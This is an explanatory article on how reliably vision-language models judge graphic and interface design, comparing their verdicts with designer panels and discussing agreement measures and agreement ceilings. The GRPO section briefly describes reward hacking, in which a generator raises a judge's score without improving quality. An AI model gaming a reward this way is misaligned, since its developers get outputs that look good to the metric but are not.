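# Reliability and bias of vision-language models as judges of visual design quality

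## How vision-language models are used to judge designs

A vision-language model (VLM), such as GPT-4o, Gemini or one of the open-weight Qwen-VL models, is a neural network that takes images and text as input and writes text. Researchers and companies now use VLMs to judge visual design. They show the model a poster, an app screen or a web page and ask how good it is, or which of two versions is better. The main attraction is lower cost. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) compared human and machine judgments of generated designs. Ten professional designers spent 13 to 16 hours each at about $90 an hour, and each of the six VLMs returned 8,640 verdicts. How closely VLM verdicts match those of designers depends on the question, the kind of judge and the measure of agreement.

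### What design quality covers

The quality of a design depends on how well it serves its purpose, such as announcing a concert or getting a user through a sign-up form, as well as on how it looks. In *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Graphic Design Aesthetics?*, An, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed the design literature, consulted professional designers and settled on four dimensions: typography, layout, colour and graphics. They split these into twelve narrower indicators, including legibility and hierarchy (the use of size, weight and position to lead the eye to the headline before the small print).

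Those indicators concern only the design itself. A client also cares whether it follows the brief, the written description of what the design is for and what it should contain. Zhu and colleagues therefore collected judgments on nine criteria, some about craft (colour harmony, visual hierarchy, mood) and some about fidelity to the brief (whether the requested colours appear, whether elements are where the brief puts them). Typography is in both groups. The craft criterion covers the choice and spacing of type, and the fidelity criterion covers whether the requested words are present and correctly spelled, so a poster can easily pass one and fail the other. Interfaces are also judged on usability, which *UICrit* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) divides into how easily a user learns the screen and how efficiently it works.

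Photographs appeal to people for different reasons than designs do, such as lighting, the placement of the subject and the harmony of colours. Zhu and colleagues argue that people who compare photo-like generated images rely on a few fairly objective cues, such as whether the anatomy is plausible and whether the picture matches the prompt, so a single "which is better" label captures most of what they think. They argue that the criteria for judging designs are partly independent, and that two posters can get the same overall verdict while failing for different reasons. This is plausible, but their data cannot show how independent the criteria are, because each criterion had its own set of 80 prompts and no designer rated the same images on two criteria.

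### From photograph scorers to VLM judges

Automatic scoring of visual appeal began with photographs. Talebi and Milanfar (2017) trained *NIMA*, an image classifier, on AVA, a collection of about 255,000 pictures from online photography contests. Around 200 people, mainly amateur photographers, had rated each picture from 1 to 10. The network predicted the full distribution of ratings for a picture, and the mean of that distribution was the picture's score.

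Layouts have also been scored with hand-made formulas, which compute properties such as alignment and white space from the coordinates of the elements. Haraguchi, Mitani and colleagues (2024), in *Can GPTs Evaluate Graphic Design Based on Design Principles?*, compared GPT-4o with formulas of this kind from 2014. They took 100 banner and poster templates, made 600 altered copies by shifting text or changing its size, and had 60 crowd workers score the results for alignment, overlap and white space. GPT-4o's scores correlated with the human scores better than the formulas did on all three principles, although it missed slight shifts that a formula can detect from the coordinates. The raters were not designers, so the findings apply only to ordinary viewers' judgments.

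Duan and colleagues got a much worse result when they asked for criticism instead of scores. Gemini Pro Vision, with no examples in its prompt, wrote 5,927 comments on 983 mobile screens, and the designers who checked them accepted 776, or 13.1%. (Six of the seven designers had two years of professional experience or less, so this was not an especially senior panel.)

### Ways of asking a judge

In pointwise judging, the model scores one design at a time. Haraguchi and colleagues told GPT-4o that a flawless design could earn 10 points, a mediocre one 7, one with obvious shortcomings 4, and a very poor one 1 or 2. Pointwise judging takes one call per design, and the scores can be averaged directly. Its weakness is that only the prompt defines what a score of 7 means.

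In pairwise judging, the model sees two designs for the same brief and picks the better one, so no rating scale is needed. Zhu and colleagues labelled the two pictures "Image A" and "Image B" and showed each VLM every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, because a verdict can depend on which image comes first. The drawback is the number of comparisons. A set of $n$ designs contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, which is 6 for four designs and 45 for ten, and using both orders doubles the number of comparisons.

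A judge can also rank a whole set of designs, either in a single prompt or by combining pairwise verdicts. According to *PosterReward* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2026), ranking in a single prompt requires a strong model and can introduce a bias towards certain positions. Zhu and colleagues used pairwise verdicts for their human raters. Each designer compared all six pairs among four images, and a statistical model turned the six choices into a ranking.

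The most demanding request is for a written critique with marked regions. The designers in Duan and colleagues' study described what good design would look like, how the screen fell short and how to fix it, and drew a box around the relevant part. An and colleagues broke this request into three tasks that a program can grade. The VLM gives a yes-or-no answer on whether a design has a given flaw, chooses the flawed region from four options (one of them "none"), or gives the coordinates of a box around the flaw.

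The usual score for a bounding box is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one shifted sideways by 50, share 5,000 square pixels and cover 15,000, so their IoU is 0.33, although half of each box lies inside the other. *Visual Prompting with Iterative Refinement for Design Critique Generation* (2024) uses IoU to compare boxes from Gemini and GPT models with designers' reference boxes. IoU measures only where a fault is, so somebody has to read the critique to judge whether the stated reason is any good.

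### Ways of building a judge

The simplest judge is a general VLM with a suitable prompt. It needs no training data, and changing the criterion means rewriting a sentence.

An older and much cheaper type works with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent an image or a text. CLIP, a pair of networks from OpenAI, computes an embedding for an image and another for a caption, and its training pushes the two together when image and caption match. Three scorers built on CLIP recur in the literature:

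- PickScore multiplies the prompt's embedding with the image's embedding (an inner product) and scales the result. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, trained it on about 584,000 choices by users of a web app who were generating images for themselves.
- HPSv2 comes from Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, who fine-tuned CLIP on a dataset of 798,000 choices. Their 57 contractors had no special training in art.
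- The LAION aesthetic scorer is a plain weighted sum of the numbers in CLIP's image embedding. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, fitted it to ratings of AVA photographs, generated images and 15,000 logos. It takes no text at all, so it has no information about the brief.

A third type of judge is a VLM whose word-generating part has been replaced with a scoring head, a small network that outputs a number. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes one built from Qwen2-VL and trained on 1.17 million human comparisons. Its head outputs a mean and a spread instead of a single score, so training can allow for pairs on which annotators were unsure. Lai and colleagues point out that only 9.9% of the images in that dataset are designs. Their own PosterReward is a judge of the same type trained on posters.

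The last type keeps the VLM's words but reads the probabilities behind them. A VLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every candidate. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Q-SiT*, take the probabilities of "bad", "poor", "fair", "good" and "excellent", rescale them to sum to 1, give the words the values 1 to 5 and compute the weighted average. With probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.20 the score is

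$$0.05 \times 1 + 0.10 \times 2 + 0.25 \times 3 + 0.40 \times 4 + 0.20 \times 5 = 3.6.$$

They use words because VLMs tend to answer in words. When they asked five models to rate the quality of 1,168 photographs, at least 97% of each model's answers were adjectives. "Quality" there means properties such as sharpness and noise, but the method can be applied to any question with a fixed set of answers. For example, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, ask Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts and use $p_{\text{no}}/(p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}})$ as the score.

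Probabilities also give finer scores than written numbers. UnifiedReward, a VLM that writes its score as text, gave both images the same score in 92 of the 202 pairs on which Hong and colleagues tested it. HPS, a CLIP-based scorer, produced no ties, but it scored the wrong image higher in 94 of the 202 pairs. Lai and colleagues prefer a scoring head because, they argue, fixed answer categories fit the real range of images poorly.

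### From scores to preferences

Most human data consists of choices between two images, while most trained judges output one score per image. The Bradley-Terry model connects the two. If designs A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0. For this difference of 1, the formula gives $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$, so about 73 people in 100 should choose A. A difference of 2 gives 0.88 and a difference of 0 gives 0.5. Scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%, because only the difference matters. A score from such a judge therefore has no absolute meaning, and scores from two different judges are not comparable.

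Training uses the formula to fit the scorer to human choices. Each choice adds a penalty of $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability that the scorer gave to the image the person chose. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B, and training adjusts the scorer to lower the total. PickScore's objective has this form (Kirstain and colleagues write it as an algebraically equivalent softmax over two scores), and HPSv3 averages the formula over its two spreads. Zhu and colleagues also used Bradley-Terry to estimate the strength of each image from a designer's six choices.

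### Measuring agreement

Studies of judges report agreement in several ways, and the numbers are not interchangeable.

| Measure | Definition | Value for random answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Percent agreement | Share of items on which two raters give the same answer | 50% on a two-way choice |
| Cohen's kappa | $(p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement of two raters and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance | 0 |
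| Krippendorff's alpha | $1 - D_o/D_e$, observed disagreement over disagreement expected by chance; works for any number of raters and with missing ratings | 0 |
| Spearman's rank correlation | Ordinary correlation, computed on ranks instead of scores | 0 |
| Kendall's tau | Pairs of items that two rankings put in the same order, minus pairs in opposite order, divided by all pairs | 0 |

All five measures reach their maximum (100% or 1) when the raters agree completely, but their values differ when agreement is partial. For example, if two rankings of four designs differ only in the order of the top two, Spearman's correlation is 0.80 and Kendall's tau is 0.67.

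Percent agreement is the easiest measure to misread because it includes agreement by chance. Suppose a designer and a judge each choose the better of two posters in 100 pairs, and they agree on 60. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, illustrates chance agreement with two observers who each toss a fair coin and agree half the time. With that rate as the chance agreement, $p_e$, kappa is $(0.60 - 0.50)/(1 - 0.50) = 0.20$. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* explains kappa as the share of agreement left after chance agreement is removed. A judge that gave the designer's answer on 20 pairs and tossed a coin on the other 80 would also agree with the designer on about 60 pairs (20 + 40).

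Chance agreement can be higher than 50% if the designer and the judge tend to prefer the same version. Suppose each of 100 pairs contains an old and a new version of a page, and the designer picks the new version in 70 pairs and the judge picks it in 80. Two raters who chose at those rates without looking at the pages would agree on 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of pairs, so 60% agreement would be slightly below chance. Small samples also make high agreement more likely to occur by luck. With 30 pairs, a coin flip would match the designer on at least 18 (60%) about 18% of the time.

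Scoring rules can also change the chance level. Kirstain and colleagues allowed ties and gave half a point when only the person or only the model declared one. Under that rule a random classifier scored 56.8%, so an unmodified CLIP model's 60.8% was only four points better than guessing. Designers also disagree with each other, so no judge can match all of them, and scores need to be compared with the highest achievable agreement as well as with chance.

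### What the scores are for

A judge's score has four main uses, and the first is ranking systems. Evaluators run several generators (models that produce images, layouts or pages) on the same prompts and compare their average scores. On captions of everyday photographs, Kirstain and colleagues found that PickScore's ranking of nine image models had a correlation of 0.917 with human preferences. The correlation for FID, an older measure of how closely a set of generated images resembles real ones, was −0.900.

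Researchers also use scores to filter training data. Schuhmann's team used the LAION scorer to cut a collection of billions of web images down to 600 million with a predicted rating of at least 5, and the developers of Stable Diffusion V1 trained it on that subset. One judge can also help select the training data for another. Ma and colleagues used an aesthetic predictor to choose the real photographs for HPSv3's training set, keeping the top tenth of each category, and Lai and colleagues then used HPSv3 to sort film posters for PosterReward's training set. The preferences of an early judge can therefore carry over into later ones.

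These models are also used to pick the best of several outputs. Kirstain and colleagues varied the starting noise and the wording of a prompt, generated a batch of images and kept the one with the highest PickScore. Human raters preferred it to the image generator's ordinary output in 71.4% of comparisons, and to the image picked by the LAION-style aesthetic predictor in 85.1%. Ma and colleagues also choose the generator this way. They use HPSv3 to select the generator with the best average score for a prompt, then the best image from that generator over several rounds.

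The remaining use, reinforcement learning, changes the generator itself. The judge becomes a reward model, meaning that its score is the quantity that training raises. The common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers first developed for language models. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 papers since mid-2025 on its extension to image generators and related systems. For each prompt the generator produces a group of outputs, the judge scores them, and each output receives an advantage,

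$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, with a limit on the size of each step. Older methods need a separate network to estimate how good an output ought to be; in GRPO the group's average does that job. The group must contain some variety, so the image version, Flow-GRPO, adds random noise along the path from noise to picture. Pairwise judges fit this scheme badly, because a group of eight images contains 28 pairs, and Lai and colleagues name this cost as the reason that pointwise judges dominate here.

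Four posters with scores of 6, 7, 7 and 8 have advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Scores of 7.00, 7.01, 7.01 and 7.02 would give the same advantages. A judge that scores every design too high by the same amount therefore does no harm in GRPO, but a slight and consistent preference for, say, saturated colours can affect training as much as a large difference in quality. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises in this way but the quality does not.

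## How far designers agree with one another

Judges are usually scored against the designer majority, the option that most designers on a panel prefer. This reference is less reliable when the designers disagree more. Two collections of human choices have enough raters per pair to measure agreement: TASTE, which Zhu and colleagues published in May 2026, and a 2025 set of 12,000 choices between app screens. In both, two people who compared the same two designs picked the same one roughly 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

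### The TASTE panels

Zhu and colleagues ran briefs for flyers, logos, presentations, social media posts and similar jobs through four image generators: FLUX.2 max, GPT Image 1.5, Nano Banana 2 and Seedream 5.0 Lite. Two separate panels of five designers ranked the results, one on the craft criteria and the other on fidelity to the brief, and both panels also ranked them by overall preference. Each of the nine criteria had 80 briefs, and each brief gave six pairs of images, for a total of 4,320 pairs with five votes each. The designers had four to ten years of experience, did not know which generator had made which image, and could not declare a tie.

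Designers may agree only weakly because they are guessing, because they share a taste that each applies unreliably, or because they fall into groups with different tastes. Zhu and colleagues used three statistics to distinguish these causes, and compared each statistic with its value for five people who rank at random.

The first statistic is Kendall's tau, averaged over the ten possible pairs of designers. A value clearly above 0 rules out pure guessing. Because nobody could declare a tie, two designers order a share $(1+\tau)/2$ of the design pairs the same way. A tau of 0.2 therefore means they agree on 60% of those pairs.

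Majority strength is the share of the five votes that the winning image in a pair receives. Random voters would split 3-2 on 62.5% of pairs, 4-1 on 31.3% and 5-0 on 6.3%. The designers split 3-2 on 46.6%, 4-1 on 36.1% and 5-0 on 17.3%, so some images win clearly. This is largely the same evidence as tau in another form. All ten pairs of designers agree on a 5-0 vote, six agree on a 4-1 vote and four agree on a 3-2 vote, so the splits imply an average agreement of 0.173 + 0.6 × 0.361 + 0.4 × 0.466 = 57.6%.

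The last test looks for cycles. Suppose three designers rank three posters A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. A majority then prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A, so the panel has no consistent order although each member does. Among random voters, 21.1% of briefs would contain such a cycle. The rate in TASTE was between 6% and 15%, and on four of the nine criteria it was significantly below the random rate. (For the other five, 80 briefs were too few to tell.)

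Zhu and colleagues conclude that the designers share a weak common order, with individual noise, and do not divide into camps. The low cycle rates are evidence against several evenly matched camps, but they do not rule out two. If three designers always prefer one style and two always prefer another, the three win every vote and no cycle appears.

The table lists the criteria by level of agreement. It also includes three collections from other fields, which Zhu and colleagues cut down to four items and five raters to match. The middle column is calculated from tau.

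| What people ranked | Mean tau | Pairs on which two raters agree | Briefs or item sets with a cycle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photo-style generated images (HPSv2 test set) | 0.302 | 65% | 6.0% |
| **Text accuracy** | 0.224 | 61% | 6.2% |
| Films (MovieLens) | 0.216 | 61% | 14.6% |
| **Spatial accuracy** | 0.182 | 59% | 15.0% |
| **Overall preference, fidelity panel** | 0.163 | 58% | 15.0% |
| **Overall preference, craft panel** | 0.159 | 58% | 15.0% |
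| **Mood and tone** | 0.147 | 57% | 12.5% |
| **Colour accuracy** | 0.144 | 57% | 11.3% |
| Sushi | 0.144 | 57% | 10.7% |
| **Visual hierarchy** | 0.128 | 56% | 8.7% |
| **Typographic craft** | 0.119 | 56% | 7.5% |
| **Colour harmony** | 0.103 | 55% | 13.8% |
| Random rankings | 0 | 50% | 21.1% |

Zhu and colleagues suggest that typography and spatial layout have firmer rules than colour. That fits the results for text accuracy and spatial accuracy, but typographic craft also has many rules, and designers' agreement on it was second lowest. A simpler explanation is that designers agree more on what they can check against the brief. Different people ranked the craft and fidelity criteria, but this probably explains little, since agreement on overall preference was almost the same within each panel.

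Designers agree about as much on generated designs as other people do on sushi or films, and less than HPSv2's annotators do on photo-style images. The comparison is loose because agreement depends on how different the items are as well as on taste. Four strong generators from 2025 and 2026 may be more evenly matched than the image models of 2023, although Zhu and colleagues kept only the best four of the nine models in HPSv2.

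The designers also disagreed about hallucinations, meaning elements that the brief did not call for, though this question sounds more factual. On 160 briefs, they marked whether each image had no, minor or major hallucinations. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.141 in one panel and 0.165 in the other. Individual designers marked between 3% and 26% of the images as major, so much of the disagreement probably came from using different thresholds.

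### The agreement ceiling

Zhu and colleagues estimate the agreement ceiling, the highest agreement with the panel that one can reasonably expect, from how well a single designer does. They describe this as one designer's accuracy against the majority of the other four. Their formula, however, uses the share of all five votes that went to the winner:

$$1.0 \times 0.173 + 0.8 \times 0.361 + 0.6 \times 0.466 = 0.741.$$

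This counts the designer's own vote as part of the majority that the designer has to match, which matters a great deal on close pairs. Take a 3-2 vote. Each of the three designers on the winning side sees the other four split 2-2, and each of the two on the losing side sees the other four go 3-1 against them. With a tie worth half a point, the five designers average (3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0)/5 = 0.3 instead of 0.6. The values for the other splits stay the same. On a 4-1 vote, for example, four designers still match the majority of the rest and one does not. The total becomes

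$$1.0 \times 0.173 + 0.8 \times 0.361 + 0.3 \times 0.466 \approx 0.60.$$

The 0.60 is a calculation from the published fractions and does not appear in Zhu and colleagues' paper. (Leaving ties out, instead of giving half a point for them, would make it 0.64.)

The corrected formula is the better measure because it gives 0.50 for a panel that votes at random, while the published formula gives 0.69 even though none of those voters can predict the others. (Zhu and colleagues list the average majority strength of random voters as 0.625, but their own probabilities for the three splits give 0.6875.) The designers' 0.741 is therefore only about five points above chance on the published formula, whereas a model that guesses scores 0.50.

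A model has no vote in the panel, so it is fairer to compare it with a designer whose own vote is also excluded. The best of the nine ready-made systems that Zhu and colleagues tested scored 0.543, which is 20 points below the published ceiling but only about 6 below the corrected figure for a single designer, about 0.60. The small model that they trained on TASTE reached 0.611 on held-out pairs. They put it 13 points short of a single designer, but it is level with one on the corrected figure. A sixth designer scored against all five would probably do slightly better than 0.60, perhaps 0.62, because the majority vote of five people is steadier than that of four.

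Matching one designer is also not the best that a model can do. A model that had learned only the shared part of the panel's taste, and none of anyone's quirks, would beat every individual member. Zhu and colleagues' second ceiling is meant for such a model. It assumes the right answer on every 5-0 and 4-1 pair and a coin toss on every 3-2 pair:

$$0.173 + 0.361 + 0.5 \times 0.466 = 0.767.$$

The assumption is crude and could make the estimate too high or too low. Random voters would split 4-1 on 31% of pairs, so a good part of the 4-1 splits in TASTE (36.1% of pairs) may be luck that no model could predict. But 3-2 votes will favour the more popular image somewhat more than half the time, so a good model should do better than chance on those pairs. The two errors may roughly cancel, so 0.767 is a sensible guess at the upper limit. A judge that scores 0.60 would then be about as good as one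 designer, but well below that limit.

Some datasets avoid the problem by excluding pairs with close votes. *Fine-grained Image Aesthetic Assessment* (2026) had ten trained annotators compare each pair of images, then filtered out pairs without a consensus. This makes the training data cleaner, but it also makes annotators seem to agree more than they do. If five people voted by tossing coins and a researcher discarded every 3-2 split, each person would match the majority of the other four on 83% of the remaining pairs.

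### Agreement on app screens

Five votes per pair measure agreement only roughly. *DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025) collected 20. GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the code for four versions of each of 100 mobile screens, and 20 people compared all 600 pairs of versions of the same screen. On average, two raters agreed on 62.4% of pairs, which corresponds to a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.248. TASTE's 57.6% would correspond to an alpha of about 0.15.

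These raters' level of expertise is less clear. Peng and colleagues call them professional designers with at least a year of experience in interface design. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2026) reanalyses the same 12,000 choices but describes the raters as ranging from students who had taken one introductory course to people whose jobs involve design tasks. Because they share the same data, the two papers count as one piece of evidence, which concerns people with some design training more than seasoned professionals.

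Agreement varied with the type of screen. It was highest on forms, at 72.1%, and between 66% and 68% on lists, diallers and search screens. On terms pages, camera interfaces, media players and login screens it was only 54% to 57%. Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to structure, because a form has a clear layout and an obvious main action, while a busy screen with many functions leaves more room for taste. This does not easily account for the low agreement on login screens, which are usually about as simple as forms. With 100 briefs spread over 20 types, each figure is based on about five briefs, so the exact order of the types is uncertain.

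The raters could also say how strong their preference was by choosing "better" or "much better", but they used these options very differently. One person chose "much better" in 0.17% of cases and another in 93.67%, and agreement on the exact option was only 38.6%. Two people who agree on which screen is better may still disagree about what counts as a large difference.

### Ratings and direct comparisons

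The same problem affects any study in which designers give marks out of five or ten. One rater's 3 may be another's 4, so an average of their marks, unlike a pairwise comparison, mixes the quality of the design with each rater's habits.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, used the same people and pictures to measure how ratings differ from pairwise comparisons. Their 15 experts judged Chinese paintings, not designs, in three groups of five, with 50 paintings per group. Each expert rated every painting in the group's set from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, such as composition and colour. After two days' rest, the experts compared 612 pairs of the same paintings on the same dimensions. Their rating habits differed widely. Average marks ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 across experts, and the share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10% to 81%.

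Comparisons produced more agreement than ratings. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement among a group's rankings to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. When Zhao and colleagues converted the ratings into verdicts on the same 612 pairs, kappa was 0.306, versus 0.373 for the direct comparisons. Some of this gap may come from the coarse scale, since rating 50 paintings with only five possible marks must produce many ties. Comparisons still produced more agreement when Zhao and colleagues used equal numbers of judgments for the two methods.

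Before building a test for VLMs on fine art, photography and illustration, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026, *Visual Aesthetic Benchmark*) found that rankings derived from eight experts' scores matched poorly with the same experts' direct comparisons. The experts also agreed substantially more on the best and worst images in a set when they ranked the images directly than when they scored them. This is a good reason to be careful with any benchmark that turns designers' average scores into a ranking, because the designers might not have chosen that order.

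In Zhao and colleagues' study, the comparisons took about 108 hours of expert time and the ratings took about 7. Some of the time spent on comparisons might be better spent on more raters. The ranking from one expert's comparisons correlated at 0.860 with the ranking from the whole panel's comparisons, and took about seven hours to collect. The ranking from three experts' ratings correlated at 0.910 with the ranking from the whole panel's ratings, and took about an hour and a half in total. The two correlations use different reference rankings, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a larger panel using a simple scale can compete with a small panel that compares everything.

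A comparison also shows only which design is better, so one of four bad posters will still rank first. To address this, Zhao and colleagues take the order from comparisons and set the scale using a few paintings whose marks the experts closely agreed on.

Comparisons do not remove differences in taste either. The *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026), on an image generator, describes a Swiss-system tournament, in which images with similar records are compared in the next round. It reports that results became inconsistent when several annotators judged the same pool of images in one tournament, because their implicit standards interfered with one another.

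### Personal taste and shared taste

Peng and colleagues conclude from such disagreement that a single quality score is the wrong target. A judge trained on pooled votes predicts average preferences, which may not match those of any actual designer. Pooled votes also don't distinguish 20 undecided people from two groups of ten with firm, opposite preferences, since both can produce a 10-10 split.

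In a follow-up to find out why some votes were so close, 13 of the 20 raters explained their choices on the 106 pairs that had split 10-10 or 11-9. They wrote 1,378 explanations, which GPT-5 helped to sort into themes. The raters mostly cared about the same things but wanted different amounts of them. On a screen that offered a paid upgrade, some preferred a light theme and others a dark one. On a Bible app, half liked the decorative picture and half preferred a plainer layout that kept to the task. Raters also disagreed about how much information a screen should hold.

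These preferences look fairly stable. The raters could revise their earlier choices when they explained them, and they kept 92.7%, though they could see what they had chosen, which makes consistency easier. In the 2026 paper, Peng and colleagues randomly split the briefs into two halves many times and scored each person's explanations in both. The median correlation between the halves was 0.92 for how far a person stressed readability over polish, 0.84 for simple against complete interfaces, and only 0.53 for light against dark themes. Random noise would not produce this pattern, but with 13 people or fewer behind each figure it is suggestive at best, and it concerns the reasons people gave, which are not always the causes of their choices.

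A more direct test is whether a personal judge predicts a designer's choices better than a pooled one. In *DesignPref*, Peng and colleagues fine-tuned UIClip, a version of CLIP already trained on web pages with artificial flaws. They trained one copy per rater on 360 of that person's choices, and another on everybody's choices together. On 120 held-out pairs per rater, the personal models predicted the preferred screen 60.2% of the time. The pooled model managed 57.5% with 20 times as much training data, and 56.7% with the same amount. The effect was smaller for GPT-5, which got 58.9% with eight of the rater's own choices in its prompt and 57.6% with eight pooled ones. However, the pooled UIClip model was better at predicting the exact answer, including the strength of the preference (41.2% against 34.4%).

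Personal data improves predictions by less than three points, and other results from the same 20 people suggest a shared standard. Individual raters agreed with the majority on 66.9% of their weak choices and 77.7% of their strong ones. Weighted by how often each kind occurred, that is about 70% of all choices, or a few points less if each person's own vote is removed from the majority. A pooled judge that always knew the majority's answer would therefore predict individuals' choices much better than any of the personal models did. The pooled model's score of 57.5% mostly reflects how badly it had learned the shared taste, so it is weak evidence of how useful that taste is.

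The 2026 paper supports the same conclusion. Its method treats a new user as a weighted mixture of the earlier raters and adjusts the weights after each choice the user makes. It predicted 61.1% of a new user's preferences before any choices, when all raters had equal weight, and 62.1% after eight choices. Most of its lead over the unmodified UIClip model (56.5%) came from pooling the earlier raters' votes on similar screens.

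Peng and colleagues then tried the method on 12 new users, who compared freshly generated screens from four systems. Screens selected by the method won 60.4% of their comparisons, while screens that GPT-5.2 selected using the user's written description of their taste won 50.9%. This shows that the selector works, but none of the four systems used the pooled votes without the personal weights, so the results don't show how much of the benefit came from personalisation and how much from a better shared standard.

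Zhu and colleagues conclude that a judge should learn one common ranking but treat it as uncertain. Training can use the vote share of 0.6 as the target for a 3-2 vote instead of recording it as a win, so that close pairs influence the model less than unanimous ones. Peng and colleagues suggest predicting how a whole population's opinions would divide. Such a judge could distinguish a screen that everybody finds mediocre from one that half the users love and half dislike.

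The remaining disagreement matters less for ranking generators over hundreds of briefs than for choosing one poster for one client. Over many briefs, individual differences tend to average out, so a weak shared preference can be enough to rank the generators. But even the majority of a good panel will often prefer a poster that a particular client would reject.

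## How closely model preferences match those of designers

When two designs are close in quality, general VLMs agree with designers only slightly more often than chance. Agreement is higher when the designs differ widely in quality, and highest when the question has a definite answer. Individual designers are not very good at predicting their colleagues' choices either, which makes the models' low agreement look less bad.

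### Choosing between designs for the same brief

Zhu and colleagues gave nine ready-made systems the same choices as their ten designers. Six were open-weight VLMs. Each VLM received the brief, a short explanation of the criterion and two images, and named the better image. The other three were dedicated scorers: PickScore, the LAION aesthetic scorer and HPSv2.1. A system earned a point for agreeing with the majority of the five designers. A VLM earned half a point if its verdict changed with the order of the images.

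| System | Average over nine criteria | Overall preference, craft panel | Overall preference, fidelity panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.543 | 0.561 | 0.577 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.539 | 0.564 | 0.554 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.536 | 0.593 | 0.551 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.530 | 0.575 | 0.532 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.528 | 0.578 | 0.541 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.539 |
| PickScore | 0.522 | 0.534 | 0.504 |
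| Kimi-VL-A3B | 0.509 | 0.535 | 0.510 |
| LAION aesthetic scorer | 0.499 | 0.495 | 0.468 |
| Random answers | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Most of the systems did a little better than guessing. Each average is based on 4,320 pairs, so differences of about 0.01 between systems may be due to chance. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.536 and the 4-billion-parameter one scored 0.530, so size made almost no difference.

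Even the best average falls short of the corrected figure of 0.60 for a single designer, but the gap is smaller for overall preference alone. On the craft panel's overall preference the six VLMs averaged 0.565, and the largest Qwen model reached 0.593, which is about as well as one designer predicts the others. (It is the best of 18 results in those two columns, so luck probably flatters it.)

The VLMs did worse on the narrower craft criteria, averaging 0.511 on typographic craft and 0.498 on visual hierarchy, which is no better than chance. This is partly because more of their verdicts on these criteria depended on the order of the images, and the half points for such verdicts pull a score towards 0.5. The six models scored only between 0.506 and 0.571 on text accuracy, which is more surprising because designers agreed with each other most on this criterion, and a VLM ought to be able to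 check whether the requested words are present and correctly spelled. Perhaps the four image generators usually got the words right, so the designers' choices depended on something subtler.

The dedicated scorers were at a disadvantage on the fidelity criteria because the only text they received was the paragraph on the design's purpose and audience, without the description of its layout and elements. Their low scores there, such as PickScore's 0.446 on spatial accuracy, are therefore weak evidence of how well they could check a brief. The LAION scorer, which takes no text, got 0.411 on text accuracy. This is too far below 0.5 to be chance and may mean that the scorer prefers photographic images with little text.

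Zhu and colleagues tested none of the strongest commercial models of the time. The nearest evidence comes from app screens. *PerceptUI* (Bougie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on BetterApp, a collection of screen pairs that designers had compared. GPT-5 chose the designers' preferred screen 55.4% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 chose it 53.7% of the time. When Peng and colleagues asked GPT-5 to predict individual raters' choices between app screens, it was right 57% to 59% of the time. These results give no reason to expect that the strongest commercial models of 2025 and early 2026 would have done much better on TASTE than the open-weight models did.

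Specialised models did far better on BetterApp. UIClip reached 75.1%, and Bougie and colleagues' fine-tuned Qwen-VL reached 79.3%. But UIClip got only 56.5% on Peng and colleagues' data, where people compared versions of the same screen written by recent language models. High accuracy on one collection of screens may not carry over to another.

### A small network trained on the designers' choices

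Zhu and colleagues also trained a judge on TASTE itself. They used a pretrained encoder with two billion parameters, which they kept fixed, to turn the brief and the images into embeddings. For each criterion, they trained a small network on these embeddings and the designers' votes. The first version scored each image separately and chose the one with the higher score. Its accuracy on validation pairs never rose above 0.583, whatever the size of the network. The second version took both images' embeddings and the difference between them, judged the pair directly, and reached an accuracy of 0.611.

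Zhu and colleagues argue that separate scores cannot express a verdict that depends on both images at once, but their example does not support this. In it, one poster wins because its text is legible and the other's is not. Scoring each poster's legibility separately would produce the same verdict.

Both versions beat all nine ready-made systems, so the designers' shared taste is at least partly learnable from a few thousand pairs. The 0.611 is level with a single designer and about 16 points below the estimated upper limit of 0.767, but the breakdown by vote suggests that it is too optimistic:

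| Designers' vote | Share of TASTE pairs | Accuracy of the network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5-0 | 17.3% | 0.653 |
| 4-1 | 36.1% | 0.600 |
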